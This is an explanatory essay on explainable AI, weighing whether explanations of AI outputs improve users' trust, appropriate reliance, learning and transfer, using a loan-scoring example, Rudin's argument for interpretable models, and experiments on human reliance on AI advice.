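# Trust, better human performance and transfer as reasons for wanting explanations of AI systems

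## What counts as an explanation, and what people hope to get from it

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, and in particular neural networks. These have millions or billions of numerical settings, which nobody can read as reasons. In this field, an explanation is information about why a system produced an output, beyond the output itself. If a bank's letter refusing a loan also names the applicant's income as the cause, it contains an explanation as well as an output.

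People hope that explanations will help users trust a system, make people better at the task themselves, and help knowledge carry over to new settings or other learners. They also want explanations for reasons of law, accountability, fairness and debugging, most of which appear in the Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019). An explanation could serve any of these other purposes without achieving any of the first three.

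### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants one point for every £1,000 of annual income and two points for every year of average account age, subtracts ten points for each recent late payment, and lends to anyone who scores at least 45. An applicant with an income of £30,000, an average account age of five years and one recent late payment scores 30 + 10 − 10 = 30, so the bank refuses her.

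This scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. The applicant needs only a copy of the card to do so. Real credit scoring can be similar. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American company FICO builds its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and turns the sum into a probability, and cites interpretability as one reason. But a simple form does not guarantee that people can follow a model. Lipton points out that a weighted sum with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

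Suppose the bank now replaces the card with a neural network that combines the same three facts in ways nobody can follow. Any reasons the bank then gives are post hoc explanations, which someone has to produce after the fact for a model whose workings can't be read directly.

A feature attribution is a post hoc explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. On the old card, these scores are exact. An average applicant with an income of £40,000, accounts eight years old and no late payments would score 56, so the refused applicant lost ten points on income, ten on the late payment and six on account age. For a network, software has to estimate the scores, for instance by fitting a simple model that imitates the network for applicants similar to this one. For a medical scan, the scores form a heat map over the image. Attributions depend on the comparison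 chosen. If the refused applicant were compared with another applicant on £30,000, income would have contributed nothing. Attributions also hold only near the input being explained, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused her a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have approved it on £45,000. The same is true on the scorecard above. The bank can establish this by altering the input and running the model again, without knowing how the model works inside. The counterfactual is more useful to her than hearing that her credit score was too low, which, as *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*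 (2020) observes, does not tell her what to do. However, the advice assumes that the bank will still be using the same model when she applies again. There is also usually more than one change that would work. On the scorecard, a clean payment record and £5,000 more income would also bring her to 45. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that the bank should offer the counterfactual that is easiest for the applicant, by her own judgment, and a bank will rarely know which one that is.

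Lastly, the bank can give reasons in words, which may come from a second model. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to choose actions in a game while another learns to describe the game situation, using explanations that human players had given earlier. Training teaches the second model to imitate the players' explanations but doesn't check whether its words match how the first model chose. Current language models write both the answer and the reasons. The reasons often take the form of a reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the step-by-step text that comes before the answer.

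### Faithful and merely convincing

Suppose the bank writes in its letter that it refused the applicant because of her existing debts. Debt is not among the three facts that the network receives, so it cannot have produced the refusal, even though she does have debts and the reason sounds right.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what actually produced the output. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible result in this case, because legal consequences depend on it.

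People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by inspection, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not have needed the explanation. An experiment can also show that an explanation improves users' performance without showing that it is faithful. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a heat map over a text highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the maps that highlight content words more convincing, follow the model more often in those cases, and do better overall, but they would have learned nothing true about its reasoning.

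Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. One test is to erase the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation method to pass every such test, since an explanation approximates the model and must lose something. They want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as a yes or no. Measurement is still unsettled because, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. The question is more pressing for language models because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues, their training favours convincing explanations.

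### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust in machines comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as a loan officer following the system's recommendation. Trust and reliance usually go together, but an operator may trust a system and have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it and use it anyway because there is no alternative.

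In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) treat trustworthiness as a property of the system. They call a model trustworthy when it can keep some stated contract, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. They call a user's trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by measuring trust before and after making the model worse. Trust that comes from something else, such as a polished interface, will not change.

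More trust is not a benefit in itself. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of using them. An explanation that makes a loan officer more confident in every score, good or bad, makes her more likely to trust the system too much, as the pilots and the ship's crew did. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues therefore say that one purpose of explanation is to increase distrust of a system that does not deserve trust.

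Lipton remarks that if trust is just confidence that a model performs well, a good enough accuracy figure would do and interpretability would serve no purpose. But Jacovi, Miller and colleagues consider a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that its errors fall mostly on one group of applicants, the officer knows when to rely on it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

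Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Suppose the officer alone judges 75 applications in 100 correctly and the model judges 90 correctly. If she accepts every recommendation, she gets 90 right but overrelies on the other ten. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that it is unfair to judge people by outcomes they could not have known, and would count their reliance as appropriate whenever the model's expected performance is better than their own. By that standard, her accepting every recommendation may be appropriate. Judging her by outcomes is harsher, but it shows whether an explanation helped her find the model's ten errors.

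Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found the measures fragmented. Twenty of the experiments used novices as participants. They also conclude that measuring trust does not show whether people rely appropriately, so a trust questionnaire cannot replace a record of decisions. Judging whether reliance is appropriate requires a correct answer, or at least a better one. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no such answer for personal and moral advice.

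### Where the hopes come from

The demand for explanations is older than neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by specialists, mostly of the form "if this, then that". Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recall in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that builders soon wanted explanations, both to test the systems and to win users' trust. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) describe XPLAIN, a program that gave advice on the heart drug digitalis. When it asked for a patient's calcium level, the doctor could type "Why?" and read that the program was checking for sensitivity due to calcium before beginning therapy.

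Physicians ranking 15 desirable abilities for diagnostic programs put explaining decisions first and never making a wrong diagnosis fourteenth. But practical problems, rather than a lack of explanations, may have kept these programs out of hospitals. A consultation with MYCIN, which advised on infections and antibiotics, took 20 minutes, staff had to type in the data by hand, and the wards had no terminals. MYCIN could also print the rules it had used, but these gave only a limited explanation. For example, one rule linked living in California's San Joaquin Valley to fungal infection, but the program contained no information about why living there should matter.

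In the same period, people also hoped to learn from such systems. GUIDON reused MYCIN's rules to teach students diagnosis. SHERLOCK trained technicians to find faults in electronic circuits. Mueller and colleagues report that after about 25 hours with it, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed practitioners with ten or more. The researcher who ran that test credited realistic problems and learning by doing, so the result is weak evidence that the explanations themselves helped.

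When neural networks revived interest in the subject, researchers began to list the aims of explanation. Lipton found five in the literature: trust, causality (using a model to suggest causes that scientists can then test), transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He illustrates informativeness with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, she cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Lipton complained that researchers claimed interpretability without specifying which meaning or aim they had in mind. Even so, the lists grew, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also includes interactivity.

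Some of the appeal of explanations of AI systems surely comes from ordinary life, where explanations serve many purposes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists learning, checking what the explainer understands, correcting the explainer, assigning blame, and persuasion. Persuasion is an awkward purpose because an explanation can persuade without serving any of the others.

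### Three claims that could be false

Testing each of these hopes fairly requires comparing people who see both the output and an explanation with people who see only the output. A correct answer is already informative, so if people improve after seeing answers and explanations together, the improvement may come entirely from the answers.

People who want explanations for the sake of trust hope that users who see them will rely on a system better than users who see only its advice. That means accepting more of the right advice without accepting as much more of the wrong advice, or rejecting more of the wrong advice without rejecting as much more of the right advice. Higher ratings of trust would not confirm this, and neither would a general increase in how much advice users accept.

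One hope is that explanations will improve human performance, so that people who have worked with them later do the task better on their own than people who spent the same time with only the answers. This has to be tested without the system, because anyone who still has it can score well by copying. Go players improved after AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading professionals, but it is hard to tell whether they learned the reasons behind good moves or just the moves.

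People hope that explanations will help with transfer, which means applying knowledge learned in one setting, or by one learner, to another. This hope combines three claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

One use of explanations is to judge whether a model will work somewhere new. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which makes them no more likely to repay. A model that depends on the ratio may do well on past borrowers and badly once many borrowers do this. Someone who can see that the model depends on the ratio might predict the failure. Explanations don't help with this if people who have them predict such failures no better than people who have only the model's test results.

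In another sense of transfer, the learner is a model. Engineers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is called distillation. The claim is that a student trained on the teacher's reasons as well as its answers will do better than one trained on the answers alone. This can work without any person understanding the reasons, so a text that is excellent training material could still be a poor explanation for a human reader.

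Finally, a person may apply a lesson to new cases. A loan officer who has learned from explanations why short credit histories worry lenders might then judge applications from recent immigrants, a group the bank's model never scored. This is harder than judging familiar applications unaided, because there she could rely on memory. If she judges the immigrants' applications no better than a colleague who studied only the model's decisions, the explanations have not helped her with new cases.

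## Three views on whether explanations are worth asking for

Some researchers expect explanations to bring all three benefits. Others think people should trust an AI system when it has passed good tests, just as they trust medicines whose workings nobody understands. A third group thinks explanations help only if they take a certain form. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, divides opinion about medical AI in much the same way. Most work in that field tries to explain opaque models. Reliabilists, who care whether a system reliably gets the right answer, oppose this approach, as do people who want designers to build readable models from the start.

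### Explanations as a way to check and to learn

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the need for explanations depends on what is at stake. If a phone's camera fails to recognise a face, little happens, and nobody needs to know why. But if a single wrong decision can injure a patient or lose a great deal of money, it may be unacceptable to rely on a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, because people need its reasons to verify its decisions. Samek and Müller think that a program assisting a doctor should explain its findings, as a radiologist does in a report, because the doctor has to fit the diagnosis into everything else she knows about the patient. When the system makes the decision itself, someone has to make sure that it isn't relying on an accidental pattern in its training data.

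Good test results can't rule out that a program relies on an accidental pattern in its training data, because the test data may contain the same pattern. One prize-winning program recognised horses partly by a copyright mark on the photographs. Samek and Müller point out that an explanation can expose such a fault from a single image, whereas ordinary testing needs a large set of examples and may still miss it.

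*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) gives other ways a high score can mislead. The designers may have given the system the wrong goal. A hiring program, for instance, should consider productivity, ethics and legality together, which are hard to combine into one number to maximise. Conditions may also change once the system is in use, as when senders of spam adapt to a filter. And a system that makes fewer mistakes than people may still make some that no person would. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in the input would change the output. A loan officer who can do this for the bank's model can anticipate where it will make mistakes before it makes them.

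DARPA took up this aim in 2017 with a programme of about a dozen projects. Its manager, David Gunning, told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that one of the main goals was "appropriate trust", meaning that users should know when to trust the system and when not to. DARPA planned to compare people with and without explanations, and to ask them to predict, for example, whether the system would carry out a new task correctly. Gunning believed that making a system explainable would inherently reduce its performance somewhat, and he was willing to accept that. Regina Barzilay of MIT told the magazine that any loss so far had been very small.

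The argument about trust is that an explanation gives users a better picture of a system's strengths and weaknesses, and that this picture lets them tell when to follow its advice. The second claim is more doubtful. A loan officer may understand well how the bank's model weighs income and still have no idea whether it is right about a particular applicant.

The hope of learning from AI systems instead assumes that they find patterns experts have missed. Samek and Müller cite new strategies in Go, links between genes and diseases, and links between chemical compounds and the properties of materials. In science the pattern is often more valuable than the prediction, because it gives information about the underlying mechanism. Scientists used to favour linear models, which add up weighted inputs, partly because they could see the patterns in the weights. Samek and Müller argue that explanation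 methods now allow scientists to use neural networks and still see the patterns. Weld and Bansal likewise say that AlphaGo revolutionised human understanding of Go and that intelligible models make such gains much easier. But Samek and Müller acknowledge that AlphaGo never explained its most famous move, and that later play revealed the move's purpose.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had funded Weld's work on AI safety, published an interview with him that compared AI systems with students of Go. A teacher can challenge a student's move, hear the reasons for it and find out what the student hasn't understood, but nobody could do this with AlphaGo. Weld wanted people to be able to question AI systems in this way, and said that such exchanges "rightfully build trust".

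Some of the benefits these researchers mention do not depend on checking anything. Samek and Müller say that a patient with no medical knowledge usually feels better after receiving an explanation, because it makes her part of the decision. Weld and Bansal note that users are more likely to accept decisions that come with explanations. This fits poorly with appropriate trust, because users may become more likely to accept wrong decisions as well as right ones. Weld and Bansal recognize this danger, citing psychological research in which people thought a claim more likely to be true simply because someone had explained it. They ask whether an explanation system should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from them. They propose letting users ask for more detail until they are satisfied, though a satisfied user can still be wrong.

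### Why good test results might be enough

People who put testing first say that AI systems, like drugs, deserve trust when there is evidence that they work, even if nobody knows how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs, because they had evidence that the drugs worked.

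They accept that explanations are valuable where knowledge is fairly complete. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand loads and materials well. Doctors understand disease much less well, so when asked for reasons they often give a plausible theory, and plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene to help prevent lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early because people taking it were getting the disease and dying at higher rates. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each should work.

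Doctors' own judgments are often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may go well beyond the published evidence, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones she acted on. It would be odd to demand more of a program than of her, especially since the program's accuracy is easier to measure. If a hospital chooses a less accurate program because its staff can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several authors regard such a preference as a "lethal prejudice", although the paper itself defends the value of interpretability in medicine.

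On this view, regulators should approve an AI system for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, after developers have thoroughly tested it on data from several places and compared it with ordinary care. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy as circumstances changed. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion after reviewing how explanation methods can fail doctors who are deciding about individual patients. They call for rigorous validation, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way of getting what people want from explanations, and they advise against making explainability a condition of clinical use. Both recommendations apply "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", so better methods could change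 their minds.

Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found good reason to discourage unexplained AI systems that make medical decisions without a doctor, but no comparable reason to discourage all unexplained medical AI.

### When explaining takes too long

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people will sometimes have to trust AI systems because an explanation would take too long to find. They support this with a mathematical model that leaves out the usual obstacles to explanation. In the model, the explainer and the listener are honest and want the same thing, nothing gets lost in communication, and the explainer can put everything it knows into words.

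In the model, each party's knowledge is a network of concepts, with links between concepts that fit together. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept the listener already has and lead the listener from there to the new one. Truong and colleagues imagine a biologist explaining protein folding to a computer scientist. The computer scientist may know nothing about amino acids but does know about optimisation, and the biologist could start there if she realised that he did.

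She doesn't know which concepts they share, so she has to try them one at a time. Let N_R be the number of concepts in her network and N_K the number that he shares. In the simplest case, every concept in her network has a link to every other, so she can try any of them next. The average number of attempts she needs, E(T), is then

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1).

If an explainer has 300 concepts and the listener shares nine of them, the explainer needs 30 attempts on average to start from a shared one. With 600 concepts and the same nine shared, the explainer needs 60. Knowing more makes explaining harder here because the listener shares none of the extra concepts.

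The two of them may also give up too early, and it can be rational to do so. Neither knows how much they share, and each failed attempt lowers their estimate. If every amount of overlap seems equally likely at the start, the first attempt has a one in two chance of succeeding. After one failure the chance drops to about a third, and after two to about a quarter. Suppose a successful explanation is worth 10 points to them and each attempt takes 3 points of effort. The first attempt is worth 5 points on average and the second about 3.3, so they make both. The third is worth only 2.5, so they stop, even if he shares dozens of concepts that she hasn't tried. An explainer who is confident that they share a lot will keep trying longer, because a few failures do little to change that belief.

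Truong and colleagues infer that the expertise that makes an AI system valuable also makes its decisions harder to explain. But by their own formula, explaining gets harder only when N_R grows by a larger factor than N_K + 1. An explainer with 600 concepts whose listener shares 19 of them needs 30 attempts, the same number as before. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing may have something in common with almost any listener. The explainer in Truong and colleagues' model also chooses blindly, while a good teacher asks what the student already knows. They regard their simplest case as the easiest, since the explainer can't jump freely between topics in a network with fewer links. A well-chosen question would make even that case easier.

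They call trust an inferior substitute for explanation. Someone who accepts an answer on trust can use it, but she can't adapt it or pass it on properly, because it isn't connected to anything else she knows. They also worry that facile explanations from language models will lead people to trust the models now and ask for fewer explanations later. They would rather people came to trust AI systems the way they came to trust calculators, through a long record of correct answers in one kind of task.

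Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research also doubts that explanation will ever catch up with the growing complexity of AI systems. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong.

### Only readable models, or only answers that people can check

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees that people need to understand the models behind serious decisions, but thinks that post hoc explanations don't provide this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong. (A black box is a model that outsiders can't read, because it is too complicated or a trade secret.) If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be a readable model that could replace it. If it matches in 90 cases out of 100, then a tenth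 of the explanations are wrong. Users can't tell which tenth, so Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanations nor the model. That conclusion is too strong, since people make good use of many sources that are right nine times in ten. But they would usually want to know that some of the explanations are wrong, and a bank wouldn't mention this in its letter.

Rudin's better argument is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons. American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether people will be arrested again after their release. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to approximate its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race as well. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation can use race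 because of that correlation and predict the scores quite accurately, yet misrepresent how COMPAS produced them.

Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two heat maps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for the answer "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, because they show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. A judge using COMPAS has a similar problem. The program does not factor in how serious the current charge is, so the judge has to allow for that separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they would see if they could read the model.

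Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate than black boxes, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and income. Many people accept black boxes because they believe it. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules produced by a machine-learning program were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by reading the results to find and correct problems in the data.

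She also gives a theoretical reason to expect readable models in many fields. A limited amount of data usually allows many models that are about equally accurate but work differently. She calls these the Rashomon set, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. Rudin suspects that large sets are common but does not claim to have proved it, and she admits that finding the readable model can take a lot of computation and expertise. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Such a rule would affect credit scoring or criminal justice, but would do little for someone using a large language model, which has no readable equivalent.

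*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, claims that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI system's answer. This is compatible with the 2018 defence of intelligible AI, which Weld co-wrote, because the later paper covers only cases in which an AI system recommends and a person decides, and it allows that explanations may be useful for debugging, audits and learning.

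Suppose someone uses an AI system to find out whether there is a way through a maze. To check a bare "yes", she would have to solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, which seem to take very long to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. The explanation need not be faithful, because the check doesn't depend on how the system found the route. But if the route crosses a wall, there may still be another that doesn't, so the check can't show that the answer is wrong.

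Whether an explanation allows this kind of check depends on the question. If the maze has three exits and the person wants the nearest, a route to the system's recommended exit is not much use, because she would still have to work out the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing her the shortest route to each exit would help.

Even an AI system that is usually wrong can help people if they can check its explanations. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies images correctly 80% of the time, helped by an AI system that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always recognise the system's correct answers, she can accept those and classify the other images herself. She will then be right in 10% of cases thanks to the system and in 80% of the remaining 90% on her own, for a total of 82%.

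But most decisions are not much like mazes. Learning that the model gave most weight to income doesn't let a loan officer verify that an applicant will repay, which depends partly on luck. An explanation can sometimes warn the user that something has gone wrong, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect such warnings to help only rarely. Wrong answers often come with reasonable explanations, which give no warning. And when a foolish explanation accompanies a right answer, the user either rejects the answer by mistake or has to solve the problem from scratch.

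### Where the views part

Gunning wants explanations to bring about appropriate reliance, and so do Fok and Weld, but they disagree about what an explanation must contain. Gunning thinks users need a better picture of how the system works, while Fok and Weld think users need a way to check its answer. Those who put testing first may wonder why anyone needs either. If the bank's model is more accurate than the loan officer, she can simply follow it. Fok and Weld reply that a person who always follows the more accurate party can never do better than that party alone. To do better, the officer has to spot some of the model's errors.

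She may not need explanations for that, though. Fok and Weld mention photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they have learned from experience that it goes wrong. A bank could give its officers the same kind of knowledge by testing the model and telling them where it fails. So in the experiments on reliance, explanations have to do better than a good account of the system's past errors, which is harder than doing better than nothing.

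Rudin insists that explanations be faithful, but Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They point out that a list of every weight in a large linear model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, yet could leave someone no closer to knowing whether the model's answer was right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* disagrees with Rudin on other grounds, arguing that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand what a system does, make doctors and system more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The first two claims can be tested by experiment. The third is hard to reconcile with the COMPAS example, because giving the wrong reason for a treatment does not justify it.

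Rudin also has an answer to the charge of lethal prejudice. If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, patients lose nothing when a hospital chooses it. The charge applies only where readable models are less accurate, and Rudin has not come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. She thinks there may be alternatives even for images, where neural networks have the clearest advantage. Her colleagues have built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads or feathers from the training images, and these have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on.

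The sides are different on whether explanations help people learn. Truong and colleagues, who think trust is unavoidable, agree with Samek and Müller that a person gets more from an answer if she understands the reasons for it. Aristotle would have had some doubts, since he observed that healers with long experience and no theory often did better than people who knew only the theory. Go players could also study AlphaGo's moves without an explanation. It is also unclear what an AI system's reasons can teach. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission. A doctor who learns this knows something about the model but not what to do for the patient, since the test result can hardly be what brings him back. A pattern that scientists find in a neural network is therefore a hypothesis they still have to test. Rudin would add that if the pattern is strong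 enough for a black box to use, a readable model might find it too, and people could then learn it directly from that model.

The disagreement about new settings is clearest in a case that both sides cite. Researchers trained a model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually treated them promptly and aggressively, often in intensive care. Weld and Bansal say the model would badly underestimate the danger to an asthmatic who had not had this care. The researchers had used a readable kind of model, so the oddity was easy to see, and a doctor could correct it or add the missing fact.

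Those who put testing first reply that the model was right about what it was trained to predict, since patients with asthma really were less likely to die when given the usual care. Using it to decide who needs intensive care would be a mistake, because that is a different question and needs its own test. They fear that readable models encourage this mistake, because people take the associations in them for causes and act on them.

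Their remedy works only if somebody notices that the two questions differ. In this case the readable model made the difference easy to notice, which favours Weld and Bansal, though a post hoc explanation of a black box might not have done as well. The comparison with medicines is also less reassuring here. A drug contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model depends on equipment, records and treatment habits that vary between hospitals, so Grote counts the risk that a model will not generalise among the main reasons to worry about opacity. Testing the pneumonia model at a second hospital would have exposed the problem only if that hospital treated its asthmatic patients differently.

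## Do explanations help users rely on a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong?

Researchers test this claim with questions whose answers they already know, such as whether past borrowers repaid their loans. They randomly divide participants into three groups. One group answers alone, another sees an AI system's advice before answering, and the third sees the same advice with an explanation. Some of the advice has to be wrong, so researchers either choose questions on which a real model makes a set number of mistakes, or simulate the system and write the advice themselves. They then count how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

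Two of the groups see the same advice, so any difference between them must come from the explanation or from chance. Comparing both groups with the people who work alone shows whether the advice helped.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate scores

In an invented example, loan officers judge whether each of 100 past borrowers repaid. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the system's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 85% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice. On a yes/no question, rejecting wrong advice means giving the right answer, so the officers' accuracy depends on these percentages.

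If the system is right about 80 of 100 borrowers, officers without explanations accept 56 of the 80 right answers and reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 68 correct decisions. Officers with explanations accept 68 of the right answers and reject 7 of the wrong ones, which makes 75. The explanations raised the total by leading officers to accept more of the system's answers, including more of the wrong ones. Officers who accepted every answer would have made 80 correct decisions, so the higher total alone doesn't show that explanations improved the officers' judgment.

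If the system is right about only 60 of the borrowers, the officers make 42 + 24 = 66 correct decisions without explanations and 51 + 14 = 65 with them.

| Correct decisions in 100 | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Following all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right 80 times | 68 | 75 | 80 |
| System right 60 times | 66 | 65 | 60 |

With explanations, the officers became worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between the share of right advice they accepted and the share of wrong advice they accepted shrank from 30 percentage points to 20. This gap is an imperfect measure, because it has to be small when people accept nearly everything, but the ratio of the odds also fell. The odds of accepting right advice were 3.5 times the odds of accepting wrong advice without explanations, and about 3.1 times with them.

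More generally, let p be the share of advice that is right, and let A_R and A_W be the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept. On yes/no questions, their accuracy with the system's help is

accuracy = p × A_R + (1 − p) × (1 − A_W).

In the example, explanations raise A_R by 15 points and A_W by 25, so they improve accuracy only if 15p > 25(1 − p), that is, if the system is right more than 62.5% of the time. Two experimenters could therefore test the same explanations on people who are equally swayed by them and get opposite results because one used a more accurate system.

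Most experiments are less tidy than this. When a question has more than two possible answers, a person who rejects wrong advice may replace it with another wrong answer. Someone who agrees with the system may also have reached the same answer by herself, without relying on the system at all. To allow for this, researchers can ask for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards. If the answers are numbers, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

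weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the system's, and u₂ is the person's final estimate. An estate agent who values an apartment at $800,000, sees a model's prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has gone half of the way, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is zero if she ignores the model and one if she adopts its figure. A high weight is good only if the advice is good, so researchers still need to look at right and wrong advice separately.

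A quicker method is to ask people how much they trust the system. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) recorded both people's ratings of their trust and how often they revised their predictions to match the model's. Raees and Papangelis concluded that ratings alone are not enough.

### Systems that are about as good as their users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to help. The systems were much more accurate than the participants, so people could have improved simply by accepting the systems' answers more often, as in the example of the loan officers. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the system's help, but the system alone was right 87% of the time.

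To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues used a system about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test. The system judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and in pilot studies people working alone judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly. On the law school questions, the system scored 65% and people scored 67%. Participants who judged more than 90% of the reviews correctly earned an extra bonus, which they could not get by always following the system.

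The comparison group saw each recommendation with a percentage showing the system's confidence in it. Other groups saw explanations as well. To make a difference, the explanations had to improve on the percentage alone, which is harder than improving on a bare recommendation because low confidence already warns the user that something may be wrong. For the reviews, the explanations were feature attributions, which highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommended answer and, for some groups, the words that counted towards the opposite answer. For the law school questions, they were short written arguments, which the researchers partly adapted from a test-preparation book.

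On all three tasks, people with the system's help did better than people alone or the system alone, but explanations did not significantly increase this benefit. On the beer reviews, participants averaged 89% accuracy when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that supported the recommendation. As with the loan officers, explaining the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the law school questions made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

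With book reviews, by contrast, people who saw an explanation of the system's wrong answers did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could easily see the system's mistakes about books, and so learned to rely on it less. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is correct, the effect of an explanation depends on which mistakes a system makes as well as on how many.

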